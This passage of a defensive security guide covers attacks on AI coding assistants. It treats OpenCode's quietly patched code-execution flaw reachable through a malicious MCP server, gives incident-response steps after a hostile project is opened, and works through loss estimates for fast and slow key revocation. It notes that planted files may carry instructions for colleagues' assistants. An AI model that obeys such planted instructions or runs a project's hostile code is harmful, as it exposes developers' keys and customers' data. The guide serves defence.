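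Pillar Security reported the flaw privately on 29 August. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, but described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. It published no advisory and requested no CVE, so scanners don't flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Users couldn't learn of the danger until Pillar published its findings on 19 October, three weeks after the fix.

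Anomaly replied that a malicious MCP server is outside its threat model, and its security policy places servers that users configure "outside our trust boundary". This is reasonable for a local server, which already runs with the developer's privileges. It is less convincing for a remote one, because a developer who connects to a server on somebody else's computer doesn't expect it to run commands on their laptop. A safe server could also later get a malicious owner. In July 2025 an almost identical flaw in another program, mcp-remote, received a CVE, and Anomaly has published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode.

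Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 would drop to 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, because the attack works only when a developer starts the sign-in.

The cause was an outdated browser helper. The Hacker News reports that somebody had pointed out the risk in 2023 and that the helper's maintainers had fixed it in a newer version, but OpenCode still used an older one. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) adds that updating the helper was the crucial part of the fix. An up-to-date assistant can therefore contain old flaws, and the user can do little about them except limit what the assistant can reach.

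Updating also can't fix behaviour that a maker considers intended, such as TrustFall, or stop malware that needs no flaw in the assistant. An update can also be malicious. Cline withdrew its altered release after about eight hours, so a team that waited a day before updating would have avoided it, but waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. A reasonable compromise is to install every release after a day, or immediately if an advisory describes a serious flaw. Skipping releases that look minor is risky, since OpenCode's fix looked minor too.

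Claude Code lets an organisation set a minimum version, which stops older copies from starting. The setting doesn't end sessions already running, and Claude Code ignores it if an administrator enters it incorrectly. The assessor should therefore check the version on each laptop.

### After someone opens a hostile project

The team should follow these steps as soon as it has a serious suspicion, without waiting for proof.

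1. **Isolate the machine.** The developer disconnects it from every network but leaves it switched on. This takes seconds and stops malware from sending more data or receiving new instructions. It doesn't affect keys that have already left.
2. **Preserve evidence.** The developer photographs the screen and writes down the time, the project's source and the assistant's version. Restarting the machine would erase its memory and the list of running programs. Nobody should ask the assistant to investigate, because that could run the hostile code again. This step should take only a few minutes, and a full copy of the disk can wait.
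3. **Revoke keys from a clean device.** Malware on the affected laptop could steal the replacements or the session of the person creating them. The team starts with the keys that can do the most damage, and includes browser sessions.
4. **Read the cloud and API logs.** Investigation comes after revocation because reading logs can take hours, during which a thief could keep using the keys. The logs may show that the thief created another key or account, in which case the team goes back to step 3.
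5. **Check shared files for additions and deletions.** A new file might contain instructions for colleagues' assistants, so they should stop using the workspace until somebody has checked it.
6. **Check published packages and websites.** The team compares what is live with the code it accepted, and withdraws anything that differs. If many outsiders install its packages, this should come before the shared files.
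7. **Rebuild the machine.** This is last because wiping the disk destroys evidence. The team reinstalls the system and downloads the code again from a checked version of the repository. Copying the old project folder could bring back a hostile hook or Git setting.

Red Hat's slightly different order for plugin maintainers is to withdraw bad releases and notify users before replacing credentials. This protects users sooner, but a thief whose stolen publishing token still works can release another bad version. If two people are available, one can revoke the token while the other withdraws the release.

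In step 3, the team can disable an Anthropic key at once and delete it later. Customers can re-enable a disabled key but can't restore a deleted one, so the team needn't delay disabling it for fear of breaking something. Removing the developer from the organisation isn't a substitute, because the older type of workspace key keeps working after its creator leaves. The team should then try each old key from the clean device and confirm that the provider refuses it. Cline skipped this check and left its exposed token active.

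### One hour or two days

Stolen API keys can lead to charges overnight. On 16 October 2026, attackers got into an older system behind OpenCode Console, an online service where some users store their model API keys. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that OpenCode told affected users to revoke their keys with each provider. The breach was unrelated to the flaw that Pillar found. Isolating a laptop would not have protected the keys, because they leaked from OpenCode's system.

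Some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before they heard from OpenCode, according to *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026). *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (FintecDaily, 2026) mentions one bill of more than $1,700 in a single day. *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed were exposed, and that OpenAI and OpenCode arranged refunds. A team can't count on similar help when a key leaks from its own laptop, because the provider may not know about the theft.

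In the booking team's case, suppose a developer opens the contractor's zip file on a Tuesday morning, on an ordinary laptop.

| Time | What happens |
| :-- | :-- |
| 10:00 | A hostile program copies the AWS key, the model API key, the GitHub token and the browser session |
| 10:20 | The developer notices an unfamiliar program and tells a colleague |
| 10:22 | The developer disconnects the laptop and leaves it on |
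| 10:25 | The developer photographs the screen and notes where the project came from |
| 10:35 | A colleague who never opened the project starts revoking: first the AWS key, then the GitHub token and session, then the model API key |
| 11:00 | The colleague confirms that all the old keys fail, and replaces the runner's keys because the GitHub token could have exposed them |
| 11:00–12:00 | Two developers read the logs, a third checks the shared files, and a fourth finds that the thief altered the website and publishes a clean version |
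| 14:00 | The team copies the laptop's disk, then wipes and rebuilds it |
| Wednesday | The developer gets new keys that have a narrower scope and expire after eight hours |

The next table compares this response with one in which the team revokes the keys on Thursday at 10:00. It assumes the thief starts everything at once, an average of 50 people an hour book through the website, and the team republishes the site an hour after revoking the keys. The highest charges are calculated from the hourly limit worked out earlier for the team's workspace.

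| Loss | Keys revoked after one hour | Keys revoked after two days |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Model charges at the highest possible rate, without a cap | $720 | $34,560 |
| The same, with a monthly cap of $2,000 | $720 | $2,000 |
| Model charges at the rate of the $1,700 OpenCode bill | About $70 | About $3,400 |
| Shared storage filled at 100 megabits a second | 45 GB | The whole quota |
| Customers who book through the altered website | 100 | 2,450 |
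| Laptops that run a hook the thief added to the repository | Perhaps none | Probably all that the team still uses |
| A 20 GB customer database that the thief copies at 100 megabits a second | All of it, after 27 minutes | All of it |
| 10,000 workspace files that the thief deletes | All of them, after 20 minutes | All of them |

Revoking keys quickly prevents most of the losses that grow over time. It can't prevent the last two, because the thief has finished before the colleague revokes the first key. The team can limit those two only in advance, by giving laptops an AWS key that can't read the whole customer database and by keeping copies of important workspace files elsewhere.
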